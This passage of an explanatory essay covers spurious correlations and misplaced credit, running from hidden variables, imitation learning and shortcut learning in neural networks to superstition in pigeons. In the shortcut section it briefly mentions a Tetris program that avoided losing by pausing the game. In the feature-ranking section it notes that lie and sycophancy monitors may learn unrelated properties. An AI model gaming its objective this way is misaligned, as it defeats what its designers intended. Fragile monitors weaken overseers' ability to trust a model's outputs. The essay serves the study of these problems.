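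One objection to the missing-variable view is that some randomness isn't due to ignorance. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines in advance when a radioactive atom will decay, and experiments have ruled out a large class of theories in which a hidden local variable does. If a Geiger counter controlled the lamp, a tenant could search forever for a missing switch and not find one. Some physicists defend deterministic interpretations, but even if they are right, a learner may be unable to measure the missing variable, just as we usually can't measure the exact speed and spin of a tossed coin.

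The reply refutes the view that noise proves a variable is missing. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that leaving out a variable produces noise and misplaced credit, because that claim follows from the averaging formula regardless of how physics works.

### Learners that act

So far the learner has only observed. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns which ones earn reward. Researchers in this field call a missing variable "hidden state", "incomplete perception" or "perceptual aliasing". Suppose an agent must turn on the lamp by pressing "up" or "down" on a panel that controls switch A. It cannot see switch A or switch B. Switch B is up or down with equal probability and stays in that position until the agent succeeds.

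An agent that always presses "up" succeeds at once if B is down and never if B is up, so on average it needs infinitely many attempts. Pressing a button at random takes two attempts on average. An agent that remembers its last attempt can press the other button if the first one fails, so it averages 1.5 attempts. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* has a similar example in which an agent must find its way from an office to a printer, and any fixed policy without memory takes infinitely many steps on average.

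Memory can therefore stand in for a missing variable, but remembering everything takes a lot of storage and computation. With two buttons and two possible results, ten attempts can produce more than a million histories. McCallum proposed in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* that an agent could treat two situations as different only when doing so helps it predict its future reward. McCallum (1995), in *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State*, combined this with short-term memory and used statistical tests to separate noise from the structure of the task. This is a practical way to tell chance from ignorance, but it works only if the hidden variable leaves some trace in the agent's history.

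#### When an extra input makes things worse

Adding variables, which seems the natural remedy for a missing one, can make a model worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) examines behavioural cloning, in which a model learns to predict what an expert would do and then acts on its own predictions. The paper illustrates the problem with two driving models that receive an image of the road. One also receives an image of the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. This model learns to brake when the light is on and drives badly, while the other learns to brake for pedestrians.

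The wrong rule can look accurate on recorded data. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and includes ten stops, each lasting twenty frames. The light comes on one frame after braking starts and goes off one frame after braking ends. "Brake when the light is on" is then wrong on two frames per stop, so it agrees with the driver on 98% of frames. But once the model is driving, the light comes on only if the model has already braked, so a model that follows this rule and starts with the light off will never brake.

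The brake light predicts braking without causing it, like the strip of light under the door. As *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) points out, an expert driver is very likely to be braking when the light is on, but switching the light on by hand would leave the probability of braking as low as usual.

The driving models were only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simpler tasks, including the video game Pong. In one version of each task, the model could also see the expert's previous action. In the video games, this action appeared as a symbol on the screen. The extra information made the model perform worse in every task. In Pong, the model with the symbol predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than the model without it, but scored lower when it played.

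De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment that Wang and colleagues ran in a realistic video game, and call its results strong evidence of causal confusion. A model given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than a model without it. But when the models drove, the one given the path covered little more than half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other. The collision counts varied widely, however, and other causes could also make a model predict better but drive worse.

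These results count against the view that a missing variable is at fault. The model that sees the dashboard has every input the better model has, plus the dashboard. In the original illustration, the pedestrian is in plain view, and the model relies on the dashboard light anyway. Covering the dashboard fixes the problem only because the right variable was already among the inputs. A defender of the view could reply that something is still hidden. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), for example, describes the hazard that makes the expert brake as a hidden confounder, a variable that affects both the braking and the light. That description is fair if the camera cannot see the hazard.

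De Haan and colleagues proposed finding the true causes by experiment. They trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs switched off, then tested different subsets and favoured those that earned more reward. On two of the tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost performance. The method needs inputs that separate the causes from the other variables, and the researchers had tried it only in fairly simple artificial settings. *GABRIL* (2025) instead tracks the expert's eyes, because where drivers look is a clue to what they are responding to.

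#### Taking one's own actions as evidence

Imitation can also fail because the expert uses a variable that is missing from the model's data. Suppose an expert can see both switches and always sets A to differ from B, so the lamp is always on. A model is trained on recordings that show A and the lamp but not B. In these recordings, A is up only when B is down, so the averaging formula correctly gives P(on | A up) = 1. When the model takes over, it has no information about B and sets A at random. It predicts with certainty that the lamp will come on whether A is up or down, but the lamp comes on only half the time.

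Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analysed this error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. They call it a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence about the hidden variable because the expert had seen it, but the model's own choice is no evidence at all. To get the right answer, the model has to treat its action as an intervention, which changes one term of the averaging formula:

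P(Y | do(A)) = Σ_b P(Y | A, b) × P(b).

The weight P(b | A) has become P(b), because setting A without looking at B gives the model no information about B. The result is 1/2. If the model could observe B, the two formulas would give the same prediction and the delusion would disappear, so the missing variable is at fault here.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice between five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. In three runs of twenty rounds, a model that counted its own past choices as evidence settled on the best machine only once. In another run, it played the third machine nineteen times out of twenty and won five times. A model that treated its choices as interventions ended up mostly on the best machine in all three of its runs.

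Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains why the first model stuck with its choice despite losing. If it picks machine 3 and wins nothing, the loss should make machine 3 a third as likely to be the best, relative to any other machine. But an expert is six times as likely to pick machine 3 if it is the best than if another machine is. A model that treats its own choice as an expert's multiplies the two factors, so the losing pick doubles the relative likelihood it gives machine 3.

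Ortega and colleagues argue that language models can make the same mistake. A language model predicts the next word from the words so far, including those it wrote itself, and it may treat its own words as evidence about what the user knows or wants. They give the example of an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu, however often the customer corrects it. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation is informative. They propose letting the model act during training and then having the expert show what the right action would have been, which requires an expert who is available to respond. They leave open the case where only recordings exist, and note that even recordings of every possible sequence would not solve it.

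### People who leave variables out

People can overlook a variable that is in front of them. Schwartzstein (2009), in *Selective Attention and Learning*, built a mathematical model of how this happens and why it can last. In his example, a student tries to predict whether people will be friendly in conversation. Everyone is friendly at leisure and nobody is friendly at work. The student always notices whether someone is a professor, but may not notice whether that person is at work or at leisure.

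| Share of all conversations | Not a professor | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| At work | 25% | 25% |
| At leisure | 40% | 10% |

If the student ignores the situation, non-professors seem friendly 62% of the time (0.40/0.65) and professors 29% of the time (0.10/0.35). Being a professor has no effect on friendliness, but it is a proxy for being at work. The student therefore becomes certain that professors are less friendly, which is an example of omitted-variable bias.

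In the model, the student pays attention to the situation and records it only if the student currently thinks the probability that it matters is above a threshold, which depends on how busy the student is. Below the threshold, the student records nothing about the situation, so no evidence can raise that probability and the omission becomes permanent. This depends on the student being naive and treating "situation not noted" as just another kind of situation, the same every time.

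In a version of the model where attention fluctuates, the student sometimes notices the situation by chance and eventually learns the truth. How quickly this happens depends on how much the situation varies among people of the same occupation. Suppose the student meets professors only at work and everyone else only at leisure. Then the bias is as large as possible, and the student has the least chance of discovering it, because occupation predicts friendliness perfectly. Even a student who is told that the situation matters has to start collecting data from scratch. Schwartzstein compares this to a patient who hears that a food allergy may be causing his headaches and has to start a food diary, because he never noted what he ate.

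Schwartzstein cites an experiment by Schaller and O'Brien as evidence. They showed people fifty attempts by members of two groups to solve anagrams. Group A did better on both short and long anagrams, but group B solved more overall because the groups faced different mixtures of lengths. Participants judged group B more intelligent. When the researchers gave them more time and told them to consider the length of the anagrams, they judged group A more intelligent. This result fits the attention model well, although it doesn't test the claim that such errors last for years.

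Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2025) studied omission more directly in *Extracting Models From Data Sets*. They showed 230 students eleven data sets, each with 27 records of an imaginary machine that had a red light, a blue light and a sound. The students took notes and later used them to predict the sound from the lights, without seeing the data again. On average, 71% of their predictions were correct, compared with 50% for random guessing and 81% for the best possible rules.

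In four of the data sets, the best rule used only the red light. In two of these, the blue light was unconnected to anything. In the other two, it was correlated with the red light, and so with the sound, but added nothing once the red light was known. (Fréchette and colleagues call it irrelevant in both cases, although in the second it would count as weakly relevant.)

| Data set | Followed the best rule, with or without slips | Ignored the red light | Used the blue light |
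|---|---|---|---|
| Blue unconnected, low noise | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Blue unconnected, high noise | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Blue correlated with red, low noise | 59% | 17% | 24% |
| Blue correlated with red, high noise | 46% | 22% | 32% |

Across the four data sets, students ignored the relevant red light 24% of the time and used the irrelevant blue light 20% of the time. Ignoring the red light lowered accuracy by 21 to 31 percentage points, compared with 9 to 18 for using the blue light. Students also tended to repeat the same kind of mistake. Of those who ignored the relevant light in a low-noise data set, 67% did so again in the high-noise version.

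Noise made omission more common. In the data sets where both lights mattered, the share of students who ignored both was 9 to 20 percentage points higher when the noise was high. This suggests that one omission may lead to others, since a hidden variable makes the outcome look noisier, and people who see a noisier outcome are more likely to ignore the variables they can see. The researchers explained the noise by telling the students that a machine might have other lights that they would not see. The noise actually came from probabilities the researchers had chosen, but the students could not have told the difference from the records.

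The results fit Schwartzstein's model only in part. The student in his model ignores the situation but gets the remaining frequencies right. In the four data sets above, 87% of the students who ignored the red light guessed more or less at random, and only 11% always predicted the sound, which would have been right about 62% of the time. Some students also had the variable in their notes but didn't extract the pattern from it. Among those more likely to ignore a relevant light than to use an irrelevant one, 30% had copied out the whole data set. The experiment used abstract machines and short records, so it is weak evidence of how people learn over years in familiar surroundings.

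Some students handled proxies well. In one version of the experiment, Fréchette and colleagues sometimes hid the red light when students made their predictions. In that version, 24% of students had followed the best rule in all four data sets. When the red light was hidden but correlated with the blue one, turning on the blue light raised these students' predictions of the sound by 79 percentage points. When the two lights were unconnected, the increase was 15 points, which was not statistically significant. When these students could see the red light, they ignored the blue one. Other students relied on the blue light even when they could see both, which a missing variable cannot explain.

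## The view that the learner's own preferences are at fault

Suppose the tenant's notebook now has columns for the two switches, the radio and the lamp, and on every recorded evening the radio was on exactly when the lamp was. No variable is missing and every entry is accurate. The rules "the lamp is on when the switches differ" and "the lamp is on when the radio is on" both fit every line, so the training method determines which rule a model learns from these records.

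The switches and the radio have eight possible combinations, and the notebook contains only the four in which the radio agrees with the lamp. A rule can give either answer for each of the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit the notebook perfectly. A learner's inductive bias, or loosely its preferences, is the set of assumptions that make it more likely to arrive at one of these rules than another. On the view discussed here, a biased sample only makes a shortcut possible, and the learner's preferences explain why it takes the shortcut.

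In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many different failures were symptoms of a single problem, in which a system learns a shortcut instead of the rule its designers intended. Their cases included a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game, and a language model that beat chance at judging arguments by looking for the word "not".

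Different learners can learn different rules from the same data. In the simplest example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could use shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A plain three-layer network learned location, and it did no better than chance when location no longer matched the label. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, would not have taken this shortcut.

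Which rules are easy also depends on the learner. In terms of height and side, the location rule has the same structure as the lamp example, because neither height nor side alone distinguishes a star from a moon. But a network that receives pixels can compute the rule as a simple sum, adding the bright pixels in the two star corners and subtracting those in the two moon corners.

Geirhos and colleagues list four sources of inductive bias: the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation method. The list includes the training data, so they don't blame the learner alone.

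### Texture and shape

The thesis has held up better than one of its main examples, a picture of a cat with elephant skin that standard networks label an elephant. The picture comes from a 2018 experiment by Geirhos and others, who combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that the test has 1,280 such pictures, made from 160 shape images and 48 texture images. A network's "shape bias" is the share of pictures it labels by shape, out of those it labels by either shape or texture. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, mostly relied on texture, while people mostly relied on shape.

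Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three flaws in this test. The textures also carried colour and pieces of outline. They filled the background as well as the object, so texture took up more of the picture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the second point, reporting that removing the background texture substantially raised shape-bias scores across 86 networks.

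Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet50, a standard network, kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, and 83% when the researchers cut each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the overall shape. With a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%.

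These figures don't show how much texture matters compared with shape. By the researchers' measurements, a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture in place, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The evidence for a gap between the network and people is stronger, since both saw the same pictures.

A ResNet50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle. The architecture was the same, so the dependence on local shape came largely from the training. That fits the view that the learner's preferences are at fault, though modern recipes change the training pictures as well as the learner.

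### Simple features

The underlying preference may be for simplicity. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. One piece is enough if positive values always go with one label and negative values with the other, while four are needed if the labels alternate across five bands of values. In the corridor, the radio rule needs one straight piece and the switch rule needs two.

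The researchers trained networks on cases with 50 features, one simple and 49 complex. The values of each complex feature fell into five bands, and every feature predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test cases, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 complex features at once left it unchanged. Networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one before training.

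The networks kept this preference even when it lowered their accuracy. In another experiment, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right, but the networks relied on the simple one and scored about 95% on new cases. ID3, the decision-tree algorithm, made a similar mistake with its 75% feature.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one layer of hidden units. Of the d inputs in the data, one was a simple feature, one was a three-band feature and the many others were pure noise. After training, the weight on the simple feature was roughly √d times the weight on the three-band one.

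This is strong evidence that the preference can be extreme, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens, because Shah and colleagues built their datasets for the study and only conjecture that the result extends to real data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature.

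### Predictive features and available ones

A model can also rely on a feature because it is easy to pick out of the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). For a network trained on photographs of the corridor, a radio filling half the picture would be more available than two small switches.

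A linear model can rely more on one feature than another simply because the first has larger values. Suppose the model must output +1 or −1, and it has two features whose signs always match the label in training. One feature takes the values +3 and −3, and the other takes +1 and −1. Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The larger feature then supplies 0.9 of the output and the smaller one 0.1. When the two disagree on a new case, the output has the sign of the larger feature, although both predicted the training labels equally well.

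In the main experiments by Hermann and colleagues, the intended feature was right 90% of the time and sometimes disagreed with the shortcut feature, so the data did favour particular weights. The researchers multiplied the shortcut by some factor before mixing both features into the network's 100 inputs, then compared the trained network with the statistically best classifier. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times as large, networks relied on it more than the best classifier did. Deeper networks were more biased, and linear models had little bias.

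They also derived an approximate formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output zero when their weighted input is negative. Such a network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

a₁²μ₁² > a₂²μ₂².

Here, a is a feature's size and μ rises with the feature's predictivity, from 1.04 at 85% to 1.28 at 90%. Taken at face value, the formula implies that an 85% feature overtakes a 90% one once it is about 1.24 times as large. The derivation relies on several simplifying assumptions, so the exact threshold matters less than the trade-off between size and predictivity.

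Hermann and colleagues found the same trade-off in image classification. They trained networks to classify birds that usually appeared against a matching background of land or water. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy on birds with a mismatched background fell much faster than an ideal classifier's would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on those birds.

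Availability and predictivity are hard to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label rose. So a high availability score on real data may partly reflect predictivity.

### How one feature starves another

An early lead can become permanent because of the way networks learn from errors. A common loss for yes/no problems is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m, the margin, is the model's score in favour of the right answer. The strength of the training signal from a case is the steepness of this curve,

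1 / (1 + eᵐ).

At the start, the margin m is about 0 and the signal is 0.5. If the radio rule brings m to 5 on every recorded evening, the signal falls to 0.0067, about a seventy-fifth of its initial strength. The network can learn about the switches only from this signal, so it learns about them very slowly, an effect researchers call gradient starvation.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed the process from start to finish in a problem almost identical to the corridor example. Each case is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). The third number matches the label except in a share λ of cases, and the others are random. The first two numbers correspond to the switches, the third to a radio that usually matches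 the lamp, and the remaining d − 3 to unrelated radios.

The learner is a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and small random starting weights. It trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a fresh batch of cases. Training goes through three phases.

A hidden unit helps the radio rule only if its weight on the radio has the same sign as its output weight. Units that start with the wrong sign switch during the first, very short phase.

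In the second phase, the radio's weight grows exponentially. The weights that detect the switches can also grow this way, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d, because the radio predicts the label by itself, while a switch predicts it only when a unit combines it with the other switch. By the end of this phase, the network's answer on a typical case is the radio's value.

The third phase takes up most of the training. The radio's weight now changes at each step in proportion to

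1 − λ − 1 / (1 + e^(−γ)),

where γ is the average size of the margin, positive when the radio is right and negative when it is wrong. Growth slows as γ rises. Meanwhile, the growth of the switch weights shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−γ), which is starvation at work.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, with high probability, the network ends up almost always right when the radio matches the lamp and almost always wrong when it doesn't. In both cases, "almost always" approaches "always" as d grows. In one version of the theorem, the network has seen about as many cases as it would need to learn the switch rule if the third number were random.

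The result holds even when the rules aren't tied. When λ is above zero, the population contains evenings on which the radio is wrong, so the switch rule is strictly better. But the proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows, so those evenings must become vanishingly rare.

If λ stays fixed, the formula has a balance point at γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 2.2 for λ = 10% and 4.6 for λ = 1%. When γ is above this point, the radio's weight shrinks, so the network may learn to use the switches. In simulations with large enough λ, some hidden units learned the switch rule later in training, while others kept using the radio. Some retraining methods depend on the network having learned to use both.

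LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a formula for how long the switches take to catch up in an idealised network with a single hidden unit. If the switch weight starts at 0.001, catching up takes about 4.6 times as long with 1% counterexamples as with 10%, and about 31 times as long with 0.1%. They have not proved the formula for a full network. The theorem covers only two-layer networks, yes/no inputs and a single spurious feature.

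### Ranking the features of a text

The theory concerns artificial inputs, but in August 2026 a researcher tested a similar competition on text. The experiments used 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and true or false. For each pair of features, the researcher trained a classifier on passages in which the two always went together, then tested it on passages in which they did not. For example, a classifier trained to separate Spanish code from English prose was tested on English code and Spanish prose, and it labeled them by language.

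Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 were usable. Each could be matched in two ways (Spanish with code, or Spanish with prose), giving 1,326 contests. The researcher ran them with two kinds of classifier. One was a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned by adjusting all its weights. The other was a probe, a linear classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and leaves the model unchanged.

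The researcher then gave each feature a single strength score, like a chess player's rating. The difference between two scores predicts which feature wins and by how much, in log-odds. The predictions in the table are for pairs the researcher left out when fitting the scores.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Share of variation in the winning margin explained (R²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
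| Trios with a consistent order (if X beats Y and Y beats Z, X beats Z) | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and harmful advice were among the weakest. A monitor trained to detect lies could therefore learn some other property that the lies in its training data happened to share. In one contest, a fine-tuned classifier confidently labeled a passage truthful because its tone was flat, even though every sentence was false.

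For the probe, a feature's strength depended mostly on how much it shifted the model's activations. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the average shifts in activations when each feature changes. If the features always occur together in training, a simple probe points along δ₁ + δ₂. When they conflict, the probe follows the feature with the larger |δ|², just as the linear model followed the larger of two features. This account fit the fine-tuning results less well, and the researcher could not determine why.

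Naming the intended feature in the prompt, for example with an instruction to classify passages by how many figures they contain, usually moved the fine-tuned classifier towards that feature. On a larger model with 27 billion parameters, this worked even when the feature was lying. Naming the feature hardly affected the probe.

Adding data also helped, but not always. In another test, the researcher expanded the training set from two to three of the four feature combinations, labelling the new one according to the weaker feature, so the stronger feature alone no longer fitted the data. The classifier then labelled the fourth combination correctly for 69% of feature pairs, but it usually failed when one feature was much stronger than the other. More than one rule still fitted the data, because "both features are present" also matches all three combinations but gives the wrong answer on the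 fourth.

The researcher acknowledged that AI systems wrote the passages, checked their labels and ran most of the experiments, and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The ranking largely held in four other language models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. A weak score may still partly reflect ability, since a small model may not know which statements are false. In the larger model, fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features, harmful advice most of all.

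### Why learners need a preference

One objection to blaming the learner's preferences is that it could not learn without them. Sixteen rules fit the tenant's notebook. For any combination missing from the notebook, eight of these rules predict that the lamp is on and eight predict that it is off. A learner that had no preference among the sixteen could not predict the lamp's state for any missing combination.

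A preference for simple rules also often helps. As Shah and colleagues point out, large networks can fit randomly labelled data, yet when trained on real labels they often do well on new cases. Several researchers think this is because training tends to find simple models. The same tendency can protect a learner from coincidences, since a complicated enough rule can fit any set of them.

This reply refutes the idea that learners should have no preferences, but it doesn't justify every preference they have. The networks that relied on a feature that was right 95% of the time, instead of ones that were always right, made avoidable errors even on test cases from the same conditions as training. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a preference for simplicity can also harm groups whose cases are more complex for the model, even when the data are balanced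 and contain no obvious shortcut.

Given the tenant's notebook, though, choosing the radio rule isn't a mistake in reasoning. It uses one feature where the switch rule needs two, and no record contradicts it. People find the switch rule more natural because they already know what switches are for. If an electrician had wired the lamp to the radio and left the switches unconnected, the same preference for fewer features would have led the tenant to the right rule.

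## The comparison with superstition in animals and trained agents

Rewards can also mislead a learner that acts. Suppose a timer lights the corridor lamp for a few seconds every fifteen minutes, whatever anyone does, and a tenant who wants light happens to turn on the radio just before the lamp comes on. The tenant keeps trying the radio, and before long the lamp lights just after another try. Each coincidence makes the tenant likely to use the radio more often, which makes further coincidences more likely.

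Psychologists call behaviour superstitious when it persists because of a reward it did not cause. Superstition is a mistake in credit assignment, which means deciding which earlier actions or cues a reward should strengthen. Researchers who train AI agents with rewards face the same problem, and some also use the word "superstition".

### Skinner's pigeons

In the standard experiment, published in 1948 as *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every fifteen seconds, regardless of what the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a movement so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted it. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, a third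 tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar, and a fourth made brushing movements towards the floor. The other two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum. None of these movements had been noticeable before the feedings began.

Skinner explained the rituals by the same loop as in the tenant's case. The bird happens to be doing something when food appears, so it tends to repeat the action, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next appears. Short intervals should work best, because a pigeon's behaviour becomes more varied as time passes after a feeding, and because every repetition without food weakens the habit. Fifteen seconds did work much better than a minute. In one case, though, Skinner lengthened the interval to two minutes once the habit was established, and the habit did not weaken.

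One bird provides the best evidence for the loop. Its ritual began as a sharp turn of the head to the left and drifted, over many hours, into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit had almost died out. The hop returned when he restarted the clock. He stopped the food again until the hop died out, but this time the bird developed a different habit when he restarted the clock, walking about the cage. The bird, the cage and the clock were the same, so the change is hard to explain unless chance played some part.

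Skinner's pigeons repeated a movement, but in 1957 William Morse and Skinner found a similar effect with a cue, which is closer to a model's reliance on a spurious feature. Cuellar (1972), in *Some Discriminative Functions of An Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement*, describes their method. A pigeon pecked an orange disc for food that became available at irregular intervals, thirty minutes apart on average. Once an hour, a blue light came on behind the disc for a few minutes, on a schedule unrelated to the food. The light still came to affect the pecking. In some cases the bird pecked faster while the light was on, which Morse and Skinner called a positive superstition, and in others it pecked more slowly, which they called a negative one. Their explanation, given in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 41* (2024), is that a stimulus present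 when a response earns food can gain control over the response, even if it was there by accident.

Cuellar repeated the experiment with two pigeons, a red light, and food about once a minute. Each bird pecked faster under the red light at some stages and more slowly at others, and one kept switching between the two. He attributed the faster pecking to periods when food happened to arrive more often under the light. He suggested that the slower pecking began when the birds hesitated at the light, and that accidental rewards then maintained the hesitation. His results support the claim that an unrelated light can gain control over pecking, but they hardly test how, because he used only two birds and could explain either faster or slower pecking.

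### What the birds brought with them

Skinner's account went largely unchallenged until Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded what pigeons did in each second between feedings. Four of their birds received food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Two of these four had more than 100 daily sessions on one schedule.

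The behaviour fell into two classes. Soon after a feeding, when no more food was due, the birds circled, flapped their wings or pecked the floor. Staddon and Simmelhag called these interim activities. Later in the interval, each bird settled into a terminal response, which usually continued until the food came. Pigeons eat by pecking, and with one exception the terminal response was pecking at the wall that held the food hopper.

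The way the pecking developed is the strongest evidence against Skinner's account. If a reward strengthens whatever comes just before it, the behaviour that food follows most often should become more frequent. In three of the four birds, that behaviour was at first holding the head in the food opening, but pecking later abruptly replaced it. *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* (Steele, 2019) reports that one bird spent over 90% of its time with its head in the opening for the first seven sessions, then switched to pecking the wall. It had not pecked the wall in any earlier session, so accidental rewards cannot have built up that response.

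Staddon and Simmelhag also studied birds that had to peck a key to get food. Between feedings, these birds showed much the same pattern of behaviour as birds that got food regardless of what they did. Requiring a peck seemed mainly to affect where the birds pecked.

Some of Skinner's rituals may therefore have been interim activities, which Staddon and Simmelhag found could be more striking than the terminal response, especially early in training. This wouldn't explain the hopping bird, which hopped more often as the next feeding approached. Staddon and Simmelhag preferred stimulus substitution as an explanation, in which an animal responds to a signal for food, here the time since the last feeding, as it would to the food itself. But they called it "not adequate as a universal account", partly because other laboratories had seen pigeons keep up behaviour other than pecking for long periods.

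Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, then found a result that fitted neither explanation. They fed four pigeons every 15 seconds, as Skinner had. Within two days all four were behaving in almost the same way, stepping from side to side along the hopper wall, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. If accidental rewards had shaped the behaviour, the birds should have differed more. If the birds had been responding to the passage of time as they would to food, they should have pecked, but none pecked the wall.

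Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food triggers parts of a pigeon's natural foraging routine. When they put the food hopper in the middle of the floor, the birds circled it, much as pigeons do when they forage on the ground.

These experiments leave Skinner's loop a smaller role. It may influence which of a pigeon's natural movements persists, but it doesn't explain why the pigeons bobbed and pecked instead of doing something else. Timberlake and Lucas found that deliberately linking food to the birds' behaviour could modify it within limits. Cuellar also describes an experiment by Richard Herrnstein and Morse, in which a pigeon earned food by pecking for nine sessions and then received it every 11 seconds whatever it did. Over the next 21 sessions the pecking declined only slightly. The free food seems to have sustained the habit, but a pigeon's natural behaviour could explain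 some of the pecking, since Staddon and Simmelhag's birds pecked without ever having earned food that way.

A pigeon's natural behaviour works here like a network's preference for simple features, since it makes some habits much more likely than others.

### When a false alarm is worth it

Superstition wastes effort, so one might expect natural selection to remove it. Several biologists have argued that selection can favour it. In 2007, Jan Beck and Wolfgang Forstmeier compared an animal learning from coincidences to a statistician choosing a significance threshold. A lax threshold leads to superstition and a strict one to ignorance, and no threshold avoids both. In 2009, Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko used a simple rule for when to act on a suspected connection:

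p × b > c,

where p is the probability that the connection is real, b the benefit of acting if it is, and c the cost of acting.

Suppose a bird hears a rustle. Flying off uses 1 unit of energy, and escaping a predator is worth 100, so the bird should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. If 2 rustles in 100 come from predators, a bird that always flees uses 100 units over those 100 rustles and saves 200, although 98 of its flights are unnecessary. A bird that fled only when a predator was more likely than not would never flee.

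The rustle in this example, however, is a relevant variable because it raises the chance of a predator. The argument covers irrelevant cues only if the animal can't tell them from relevant ones. Suppose half of the rustles come from the treetops and never involve a predator, while 4% of those from the grass do. A bird that can't distinguish them still faces an average risk of 2% and should flee from both, although its response to the treetop rustles is superstition. Learning the difference would save it 50 units for every 100 rustles, which is worthwhile only if the learning takes fewer units than that.

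In 2011, Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt also considered what an animal loses by testing whether a ritual works. It can find out only by sometimes skipping the ritual, and if the ritual does work, it misses the benefit each time it skips. In their model, superstitions are more likely when the animal loses little by performing the ritual compared with the apparent benefit, and when it already tended to expect the ritual to work. A caged pigeon with nothing else to do before the next feeding loses little by turning in circles. The argument shows that a tendency to superstition can be useful to an animal. It isn't evidence that any particular ritual began that way, and the pigeon experiments suggest that many did not.

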